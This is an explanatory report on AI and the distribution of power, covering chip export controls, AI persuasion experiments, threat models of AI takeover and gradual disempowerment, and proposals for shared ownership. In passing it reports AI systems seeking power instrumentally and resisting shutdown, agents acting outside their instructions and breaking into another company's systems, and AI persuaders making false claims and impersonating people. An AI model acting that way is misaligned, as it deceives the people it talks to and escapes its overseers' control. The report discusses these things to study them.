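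Critics argue that the controls have sped up the development of Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies stepped up chip development after 2022 and that Huawei's Ascend 910C became usable for training models, though it was still slower than Nvidia's chips. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia in China, according to Epoch AI. This is limited evidence for the critics' claim, since Huawei could have taken the lead simply because Nvidia was unable to sell its best chips there.

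Even if the critics are right, the controls could hold China back for years before they began to help it. Suppose China would have bought a million chips a year without controls. With controls it gets 300,000 in the first year, all made in China, and its factories double their output every year. After three years it has 2.1 million chips instead of 3 million, and after four years it has 4.5 million instead of 4 million. The controls would have worked if the decisive period was the first three years, and backfired if it came later. American controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to prevent such growth. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China's chip industry was probably "many years behind", though he has an interest in saying the policy works.

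Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that selling the H200 would keep China dependent on American hardware and discourage its own chipmakers. His argument looks weaker after 2026, when the United States offered the chips and China mostly declined them and kept supporting its own industry. China might have bought them if the United States had never cut it off, but Chinese companies had already learned from the earlier controls that American supplies could stop.

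### Countries with neither chips nor leading models

People in most countries can still use AI that runs on someone else's chips. *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report from the United Nations Development Programme, says that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70 per cent of them in developing countries. A nurse in a country with no data centres can ask the same model as a nurse in California and get the same absolute benefit from a correct answer.

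Developing countries have more than 80 per cent of the world's people, so UNDP's figures imply that about one person in eight there uses AI, compared with about one in four elsewhere. The gap is much wider at the extremes, with two people in three using AI in some rich countries and only about 5 per cent in many poor ones. More chips would do little for people without reliable electricity or an internet connection. UNDP's regional chief economist, Philip Schellekens, expects AI to increase inequality between countries, which had been falling for 50 years, according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025).

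Rented access also exposes a country to decisions it has no part in, such as the US order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June. Under the November rule, companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need American licences for advanced chips unless they belong to a US-based group. A Malaysian data centre must find out who owns its customers, and suppliers may have to refuse it chips if it won't share enough information about them. These countries also pay foreign companies for AI services, and those companies' profits are hard to tax.

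In ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, Vili Lehdonvirta, one of the Oxford researchers, compares countries that control AI computing to oil producers. The comparison fits rented computing best, since a supplier can stop the service at once. Chips that a country owns keep working after an embargo begins, unlike a power station that has run out of oil. Owning some chips can therefore keep hospitals and tax offices running through a dispute, even if the country can't afford to train a leading model.

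Almost no country can be fully independent in AI. Brookings (2026) identifies bottlenecks in minerals, energy, chips, data and skilled workers, and recommends "managed interdependence", which means finding out where a country depends on others, using several suppliers and making it easy to switch between them. Even the United States relies on Taiwan to manufacture most advanced AI chips, and China has at times banned exports to it of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns that giving up the best foreign models for the sake of independence is also a serious risk. This seems right for a poor country. It could rent the best model for most work and keep a weaker open-weight one for emergencies, which would cost far less than building its own.

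### Sabotage and the fear of a decisive lead

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI may try to stop that rival while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this could produce a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Major powers can already threaten one another's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks. If each expects the others to sabotage any project that seems likely to bring dominance, none has much reason to attempt one.

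Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding in this way, and sabotage would halve it. Sabotage then makes sense if the government thinks domination would be more than ten times as bad as the likely retaliation. Many governments would think so, and they might attack even though the project would probably have failed anyway.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks. They compare their work with Cold War analysis of mutual assured destruction, the expectation that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating nuclear reply. But nuclear deterrence depended on signals that both sides could recognise, such as a missile launch, whereas AI progress is gradual and mostly happens inside companies. Even with Anthropic's help, METR was unsure whether the company's research would soon hit a bottleneck. A foreign government with less information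 could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The victim might not know whether a failed training run was sabotage or an ordinary fault, and if it did, it could rebuild in secret.

In this theory, chip controls may lengthen the American lead, but they also give China more reason to fear that lead and less chance of catching up peacefully.

The two governments have begun to discuss some of these risks. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington on 25 September 2026, they announced a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) describes the result as a continuing dialogue and talks on how to notify each other of incidents, with nothing binding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese computer system by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging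 Face, a quick explanation through the channel might stop China from treating it as an attack. The channel would do less to ease the fear of a decisive lead, because neither side has to reveal how advanced its research is.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its rule on rented chips. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even in Bessent's version, the agreement limits only how armies use AI, and both countries remain free to build as large a lead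 in chips and research as they can.

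## AI systems that out-argue people

An agreement that people must take part in major military decisions offers less protection if AI systems can persuade those people. Elections and donations also depend on persuasion, so an AI system that argues better than any human could affect who holds power in a democracy. This gap in ability is between AI systems and everyone, including the systems' owners.

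### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted by text with a human persuader or an AI model, without being told which. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

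The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, 56 world championship debaters, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for about an hour and a half, and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

The AI models moved people's views by about 14 points on average, about 6 points more than either debaters or canvassers did. Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

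In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These donations are very small. In the firm's years of real fundraising for the charity, donors gave an average of £36.50 each of their own money. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, doubts that a result about fractions of a pound tells us much about ordinary giving.

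### Why the AI was more persuasive

The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write in the time available. The table compares the AI with the debaters before and after coaching that let them practise against it and see what it would have said. It also includes an AI limited to human speed and human-length messages.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
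|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

The coached debaters did as well as the slowed-down AI. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down one made about 12. Across humans and AI, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. This doesn't prove that the claims themselves changed people's minds, because slowing the AI down also changed the rhythm and length of its messages.

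If volume is the main reason, the gap could be much smaller in speech, though the experiments didn't test this. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute in the chat, including time spent reading and thinking, and people normally speak much faster than that. An AI on the telephone also has to speak slowly enough for the listener to follow.

An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

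The project also made a small open-weight model much more persuasive. At each turn the model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that groups with little computing power could build highly persuasive AI. That conclusion may be premature, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 56,283 persuasive conversations. A small group would need a comparable model and a lot of data.

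Models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling another model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false.

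### From a paid chat to an election

Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

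Other experiments have measured voting intentions. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one participant in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, changed their intended vote after talking to a partisan chatbot. About a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later. Suppose a campaign in a country with ten million voters gets 1 per cent of them, or 100,000 people, to talk to one. At the American rate, 4,000 would change their intended vote, and perhaps 1,300 of those changes would last a month. That could decide only a very close election.

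Getting 100,000 people to talk to a campaign's chatbot would also be hard. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that attention is scarcer than good arguments. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. On those figures, a campaign with AI persuades at most about twice as many voters per dollar, so a rival without AI could keep up by spending about twice as much.

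The 2026 study is a preprint, released before journal review. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a friend or family doctor might be much more persuasive than a canvasser. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, as a real campaign worker could. The researchers have published their data but only 24 example transcripts, partly because the transcripts could help someone train a persuasive model.

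Laboratory rules may also make AI less persuasive in experiments. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly posted comments by GPT-4o in an online debating forum, where it did better than about 98 per cent of users. In OpenAI's own test, in which paid raters judged written arguments, the model had scored at about the 78th percentile. The secret accounts lied freely, and one pretended to be a rape victim. Even so, Linch puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between a typical person's and a typical professional's, mainly because its effects outside experiments look small. The apparent lack of large effects is weak evidence, since successful secret persuasion would be hard to see.

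Much of the benefit of persuasion comes from being more persuasive than your opponent, so if two parties use the same AI to argue for opposite sides, much of their effort cancels out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying the AI could still gain power, because it decides which positions the model will argue for. If the model wrote excellent arguments for a tax cut but none against it, equal access wouldn't help the tax cut's opponents.

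### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

The AI models in these experiments had no stake in British politics and argued for whatever position the researchers gave them. This fits an argument that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made in the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They say intelligence helps a creature reach its goals but doesn't supply them. Humans want to survive and dominate because evolution favoured ancestors who did. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so they needn't have either drive.

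LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight for dominance because the strongest get to mate. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. The Swedish records partly support this, since doctors outscored both members of parliament and chief executives. But the politicians and executives were well above average, so ability seems to help people who already want power.

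The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. Parlons Futur quotes his example of a robot sent for coffee: "it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead." Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, and so are money, computing power and influence over people. A system could therefore seek power as a step towards an ordinary goal.

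How much reason an AI system has to seek money and influence depends on its task. A robot that has to bring one cup of coffee within ten minutes gains nothing from having two million dollars instead of one. An agent that has to increase a company's profits year after year can always use more money and influence, and companies have good reason to want such agents.

LeCun thinks engineers would have to be extraordinarily careless to build a machine that took over. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes in a reply, LeCun compares it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. Competent engineers wouldn't do that on purpose, but they can't yet predict everything their systems will do. In 2026, AI agents under test acted together outside their instructions, so power may pass to AI systems as well as to their owners.

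In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares our possible future to the gorillas' situation. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but whether gorillas survive depends mostly on what people do. The people who clear their forests generally want farmland or timber and have nothing against gorillas. But some gorilla populations have recovered because people decided to protect them.

The comparison with gorillas shows that a more capable species can be dangerous without being hostile. It is less useful for explaining how humans would end up in the gorillas' position. Gorillas didn't design humans, test them or decide which jobs to give them, but people do all of this with AI. Someone who expects humans to lose control has to explain why humans would give it up.

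### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a machine that wants power. It starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to do the work. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there, but Kulveit and colleagues think it may protect us even more than our votes do.

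Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Workers earn about 60 per cent of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. If AI does more of the work, a smaller share of income will go to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want. People might still grow richer through investments or government payments while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people struggled to afford necessities.

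Ideas have depended on people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas themselves, so they could keep a belief in circulation even as it destroyed the people who held it. They could also test many versions of a message and keep the one that spreads best, whether or not it is true.

Like Carvalho, Kulveit and colleagues stress how much rulers need other people. They argue that this need is partly why states built schools and extended the vote. They point to countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers need less from their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI for administration and policing might also listen to its citizens less. Elections could continue, but officials would rely on AI to draft laws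 and explain what those laws meant.

Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If a government responds by paying everyone an income from AI's earnings, people are better off, but they depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. Competition between companies and between armies keeps the process going. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and that humans might eventually be unable to get even what they need to survive.

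### Would people let it happen?

*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticises this and similar scenarios for leaving out important mechanisms, and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. But if millions of people lost their jobs, many companies would lose customers, and voters would probably elect politicians who promised to slow AI down. This is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly in its early stages, when people still cast the votes and staff the police. It is less reassuring if the economy grows so fast that most people feel better off and see no reason to resist.

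It is also unclear how far this is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the paper for showing how competition contributes to two familiar risks: AI that pursues the wrong goals and power concentrated in too few hands. If neither happened, and everyone had an AI adviser that served their interests, the advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise.

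A warning may not be enough, though. Suppose there are 100 companies, and each can save $10 million a year by replacing its staff with AI. Each time one does, the lost wages reduce spending, which costs every one of the 100 companies $150,000 a year. Any one company gains by replacing its staff, but if all of them do it, each saves $10 million and loses $15 million. An honest AI adviser could explain this to every chief executive, and each company would still do better by replacing its staff unless a law or an agreement stopped them all.

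The comparison with oil states is less convincing. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remains one of the world's most democratic countries after earning enormous sums from it. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a government has another source of income. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so their government still needs them.

People's control over government and the economy is mostly collective. One voter has almost no influence on a national election, and no individual runs the economy, but millions of voters can remove a government and a strike can shut down a railway. Gradual disempowerment would weaken this collective power, which would be a serious loss even though individuals never had much power of their own.

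### AI that serves a few people, and AI that serves nobody

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish gradual disempowerment from the more common worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group. A dictator with an army of obedient machines would be a disaster for almost everyone else, but the machines would be doing what the dictator wanted. In gradual disempowerment, even the owner of the largest AI company might be unable to change course, because a company that held back would lose business to others. AI would then serve nobody, even though people had good reasons to use more of it at every step.

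People often merge these two fears because in both, ordinary people lose power once the powerful no longer need their work. The difference is whether anyone could still make the AI systems do something different. If a president or chief executive could, the danger comes from that person's intentions and the lack of anyone to stop them, but replacing the president wouldn't help if nobody could control the systems.

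Spreading access to AI works fairly well when the danger is that AI serves only a few people. If only one political party has a highly persuasive AI, giving its rivals the same model removes much of the advantage. Rival companies and governments with similar AI can also resist someone who tries to seize power.

Giving more people access to AI works less well against AI that serves nobody. Once both parties have persuasive chatbots, neither can switch its own off without losing ground to the other. Voters hear far more claims, many of them false, and public opinion comes to depend on which chatbot can produce more claims, though both parties may not have wanted this. Similarly, a company with capable agents is under more pressure to replace its staff if its competitors have such agents too. And the more people run powerful agents, the more likely it is that someone will lose control of one.

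Wider access to AI still helps somewhat, since a voter could ask her own assistant to check the 37 claims that a campaign's chatbot has just made. But having an assistant would not make companies or governments continue to need her. That would require limits on AI that apply to all competitors at once, and such limits have their own drawback if they keep the strongest AI in fewer hands.

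## Proposals to spread income and ownership

AI could make every worker equally good at a job and still leave most of the income to the AI's owners. *When AI Levels the Playing Field* (Chen and Meng, 2026) argues that when skill no longer sets workers apart, more of the value goes to things AI can't copy, such as private data, computing power and an established customer base. A few companies own most of these. The model doesn't determine whether inequality rises overall, because that depends partly on whether good AI stays proprietary or becomes a cheap commodity.

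If inequality does rise, governments could tax the owners and pay everyone an income, or they could make everyone an owner.

### How inequality can rise when nobody's holdings change

Growiec and colleagues compare these proposals in a simple model of an economy. In the model, producing anything takes physical capital, including buildings, machines, robots and chips, and thinking to direct it, which either people or AI can do. For example, a truck needs a driver, who may be a person or a program, but neither can deliver anything without the truck.

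Income therefore goes to people who work, people who own capital and people who own AI. The model measures inequality by the variance of income. To calculate it, express each person's income as a multiple of the average, then take the average squared distance from 1. Before taxes and payments from the state, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = s_H^2\sigma_H^2 + s_K^2\sigma_K^2 + s_{AI}^2\sigma_{AI}^2 + \text{covariance terms}$$

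Each $s$ is the share of all income that goes to human labour (*H*), physical capital (*K*) or AI. Each $\sigma^2$ on the right measures how unequal people's incomes from that source are. The covariance terms raise total inequality if the people who get a lot of income from one source also tend to get a lot from another, as highly paid people with large shareholdings do.

Growiec and colleagues expect the variance to be smallest for labour, larger for capital and largest for AI. Suppose it is 0.5 for labour and 5 for capital, ignoring AI and the covariances. If 60 per cent of income comes from labour and 40 per cent from capital, the total variance is 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 5 = 0.98. If labour's share falls to 10 per cent and capital's rises to 90, the total is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 5, or about 4.06. This measure of inequality roughly quadruples, although everyone has the same relative skill and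 owns the same fraction of the capital as before. With a correlation of 0.5 between labour and capital income, the variance would roughly triple, from 1.36 to 4.20.

### Why chips and robots might become the scarce factor

As long as AI is only a tool, Growiec and colleagues expect its effect on inequality to be temporary. AI's owners earn a growing share of income at first. But as AI becomes abundant, the people who can use it remain scarce, so more of the income goes back to them.

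Partial automation, in which AI does some essential tasks alone, has a larger and longer-lasting effect. Workers move into the tasks that only people can do, and their pay rises because those tasks limit total output. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and would pay more for them. Inequality eventually falls back towards its earlier level.

Under full automation, AI does every essential task better than people, so human work is no longer scarce. The owners of AI software might earn enormous sums for a while. But a company can copy a driving program onto a million trucks in a day, whereas somebody has to build each truck. Growiec and colleagues expect software to become so plentiful that its share of income falls towards zero, while physical capital, especially chips and robots, earns nearly everything. Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership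 of capital.

The claim about software is less certain than the claim about labour. If one company had by far the best driving program and kept it secret, it could charge truck owners nearly as much as the program saved them. Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of their model, although they expect AI to produce natural monopolies. The model also has no dates, so a "temporary" rise in inequality could last for most of someone's working life.

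Lower inequality isn't always good news, either. In another of their scenarios, AI systems come to own most of the capital themselves. Inequality among people may then fall, but only because people are left with a shrinking share of the economy.

### Basic income and who pays for it

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Its effect on inequality depends on who pays for it. Suppose one person earns $20,000 a year and another earns $80,000. If each receives $10,000 and neither pays for it, the gap between them stays at $60,000. If a 20 per cent tax on both incomes pays for it, they end up with $26,000 and $74,000, and the gap falls to $48,000.

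According to Growiec and colleagues, trials have generally found that people with a basic income work only slightly less and feel better off, but no country has introduced one permanently. Trials can't show what would happen if a whole country had to pay for a basic income. Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $4 trillion a year, most of what the federal government collects in taxes.

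A fixed payment would also shrink relative to average income in a fast-growing economy. If it starts at 20 per cent of average income and average income grows by 10 per cent a year, it falls to only 3 per cent after 20 years. Growiec and colleagues therefore want to tie the payment to total capital income, though they expect capital owners to lobby to make it rise more slowly.

The table gives their conclusions about the long run, which are the same for partial and full automation. In every row except the first, the tax or permit pays for a basic income.

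| Policy | Ownership of capital | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | More equal | Lower |
| Tax on capital, including compute and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Permits to build compute and robots | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land | Unchanged | Slightly lower, less certain |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Slightly lower, less certain |
| Tax on AI use (token tax) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

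A token tax charges for each piece of text an AI model processes. In the short run it could reduce inequality more than a capital tax does, because so few people own AI. But if AI software eventually earns almost nothing, there will be little to tax. A company that owns both a model and the data centre it runs on could also avoid a tax on the value of AI services by charging little for the model and a lot for the hardware.

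Taxing the hardware is more promising, because hardware becomes the scarce factor in the model. The 25 per cent that the US government collects on H200 chips sold to China works like a small compute tax on exports. On the $2.4 billion in Chinese sales that Nvidia reported for its autumn quarter, it would bring in about $600 million, or less than $2 per American. A robot tax would also require deciding which machines are robots. An energy tax avoids this problem because electricity meters already exist, and nobody can move land abroad to escape a land tax. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, which limits what taxes on them could raise.

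Consumption taxes could help during the transition, because they also tax people who live off investments and don't penalise saving. But they are hard on poor people, who spend most of what they have, unless rates rise with spending. They would also fail under full automation if AI systems used much of what the economy produced for purposes other than human consumption.

### Permits and grants of compute

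Governments could charge for permission to build chips and robots instead of taxing them every year. In a plan by Larsen and colleagues (2026), which Growiec and colleagues discuss, countries agree on a limit for total production, auction permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. The charge would be harder to evade than a tax because companies would have to pay before they built anything. But a limit would make existing chips more valuable, so their owners would gain unless they had to buy permits too. Any country that refused to join could also attract companies that didn't want to pay.

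A state could also give people computing power. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a "universal basic compute", in which everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power and could use it, sell it or give it away. Someone with no use for their share could rent it to a company and live partly on the rent.

How well the grant holds its value depends heavily on what people receive. A fixed number of tokens would quickly lose value. Tokens from Anthropic's best restricted model became about two-thirds cheaper between April and November 2026, so a grant worth $100 in April would have been worth $32 in November. A fixed set of chips would wear out or become obsolete within several years. A permanent right to, say, one ten-billionth of the country's computing capacity would hold its value much better under full automation, because it would grow with that capacity.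 It would therefore be very similar to a share in a company that owns data centres.

### Giving everyone a share of the capital

Universal basic capital gives every citizen a share of productive assets and the income from them. In one version that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies hand part of their stock to a public fund, which gives everyone an equal number of "supershares". People must not be able to sell or accumulate these, or ownership could become concentrated again. This happened in Russia in the 1990s, after the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen gained control of some of the most valuable companies.

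Such a fund would have to be large to offset the effect of automation. In the variance formula, a fund that holds a fraction *f* of all capital on everyone's behalf multiplies the variance for capital by $(1-f)^2$. In the earlier example, where automation raised total variance from 0.98 to 4.06, a fund with 5 per cent of all capital would reduce the total only to 3.66. A fund with half of all capital would reduce it to 1.02, almost the level before automation.

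A 50 per cent tax on capital income, paid out equally, would have the same effect on incomes in this example. The main difference is that under the tax the same few people still own the capital, and can move it, hide it or campaign against the tax every year. Under basic capital, they no longer own half of it.

### What politicians and companies have offered

Several American politicians and AI companies proposed forms of public ownership in 2026. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that called for a national wealth fund, with AI companies providing some of the initial money, according to The Next Web (2026). The fund would invest in AI companies and other companies that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper also suggested higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income, and possible taxes on automated labour.

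In June Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. According to Financial Express' *50% tax on AI companies?*, the companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund. The governor of California, Gavin Newsom, called for a federal fund with a major stake in AI, and President Trump said he would talk to AI executives about "giving back something to the public". Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism then existed for giving Americans such a stake.

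OpenAI then suggested giving the US government 5 per cent of the company if its leading American rivals did the same, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI's 5 per cent would have been worth about $42.6 billion, or $125 per American. If the fund paid out 4 per cent a year, each person would get $5, or $50 if the fund held half of OpenAI.

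To pay everyone $1,000 a month at the same rate, a fund would need about $100 trillion, roughly 120 times OpenAI's value at the time. Norway's oil fund is that large relative to the country's population, with more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. But Norway has fewer than six million people and has invested its oil revenue for decades. An American AI fund could replace most people's wages only if AI companies became far more valuable than they are now, which is also when people would be most likely to need it.

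The US government has bought shares in many companies, with most of the money going into Intel. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that the government did this without approval from Congress, and that Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia. These stakes don't give individual citizens a claim on the profits.

### Promises made before the profits arrive

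A company could also commit to sharing its profits without waiting for a law. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those ever became extraordinarily large, for example more than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That threshold is now about $1.2 trillion a year, more than any company has ever made in annual profit. Signing costs a company very little, because it will probably never have to pay.

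Suppose a company promises 20 per cent of its profits above the threshold and then earns $2 trillion in a year. It would owe $160 billion, which is about $20 for each person in the world. That wouldn't replace anyone's income in a rich country, but it could pay for a lot of medicine in a poor one. The money would also reach countries that couldn't tax the company.

The promise would be hard to enforce. A company that earned more than most countries produce would have the best lawyers and plenty of influence over the governments whose courts had to enforce it. It could also keep its reported profits low by spending the money on new data centres. Or it could change the arrangement before it had to pay, as OpenAI did. From 2019 OpenAI limited what investors could earn and reserved anything above the limit for the nonprofit that controlled the company. In its 2025 restructuring it dropped the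 limit and gave the nonprofit a large block of shares instead.

In October 2026 Anthropic promised a share of its stock, instead of its profits, to the public. It will give 5 per cent of its shares to a new fund if stockholders agree, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Its board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent increase in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. Together, the fund and donations pledged by the founders and employees would put about 20 per cent of the shares towards public purposes, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

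How much the fund will get is unclear. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the baseline or explained how it will measure increases in its value. Suppose the company's value grows tenfold. If Anthropic measures each 50 per cent increase from the previous step, it passes five steps and the fund could reach 15 per cent. If it measures each from the original baseline, it passes 18 steps and the fund could reach 41 per cent. The board could also choose to add nothing.

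### If full automation never comes

These proposals could be unnecessary if people remain essential to the economy. In Growiec and colleagues' model, inequality then falls back without any new policy. But shared ownership costs little in that case, because the public's shares take little from other owners if AI companies disappoint. If the companies come to dominate the economy, the public already owns part of them and doesn't have to win a political fight with them.

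Shared ownership is less useful to a worker who loses a job before AI companies make large profits. Futurism's *OpenAI Says Not to Worry About UBI, Because It Has Another Idea* objects that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the booms and busts of the technology industry. Investing in many kinds of companies would reduce that risk but not remove it. An unemployed person still has to pay rent after a stock market crash, so a fund could add to unemployment insurance but couldn't safely replace it.

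### If capital moves abroad

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, a high and progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In the past, the inequality created by the saving of the rich partly corrected itself, because more hammers made each hammer less valuable and the workers who used them more valuable. If robots can swing the hammers, wages no longer rise and the people who save the most pull ever further ahead.

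Trammell and Patel accept that such a tax would slow growth, because it would discourage saving in an economy that grows by building more machines. They still expect it to be worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. They also suggest taxing large inheritances more heavily, because people care less about their heirs' money than their own, and much of what they leave is there only because they died sooner than they had planned for.

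Capital flight is harder to solve, and full automation would make it worse. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the existing machines where they are but puts all new earnings into the other country. At a 5 per cent return, it takes about eight years before the low-tax country holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one. At a 100 per cent return, it takes less than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so they could be built almost anywhere.

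The two writers hope that countries will coordinate, perhaps using AI to monitor the agreement, but they admit this will be difficult. Tax havens today stay small because they have few people, but one full of robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Public ownership partly avoids this problem. A fund that owns 10 per cent of a company owns 10 per cent of its factories in every country. Taking the shares could still scare off investment. *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History* (Hemel, 2024) explains that a tax on existing savings can't change people's past decisions, so in theory a government could take everything once without harming the economy. But a government that takes half of OpenAI can't easily convince investors that it won't take half of the next successful company.

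### Countries with no AI companies to tax

Most countries couldn't seize shares in a leading AI company. If foreign companies earned most of the profits from AI in Kenya, the formula would show less inequality among Kenyans, but only because the largest gains had gone abroad. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones after full automation. These countries have grown quickly by giving modern equipment to workers who had little of it, which wouldn't help if nobody needed the workers.

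Sanders argues that the public has a claim to AI's profits because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. If he is right, Kenyans have a claim too, but his fund would belong to Americans. Growiec and colleagues mention a proposal to base companies' contributions on their sales in each country, which would give a country some revenue even from companies with no office there. But a poor country would collect little, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies this way.

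Any government can buy shares in listed companies, as Norway does, but poor governments have little money to invest. Many of the most valuable AI startups also stay private for years, and only large investors can buy in during that time. A windfall clause, or a fund like Anthropic's that chose to pay people abroad, wouldn't require any action from poor governments, but it would still leave them dependent on a foreign company's generosity.

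### Income without control

Trammell and Patel would rather spread ownership of capital than share only the income from it, because a basic income leaves people dependent on whoever pays it. They think democracy can survive without human labour, and that redistribution would become easier in one respect, because nobody would need high pay as a reward for hard work.

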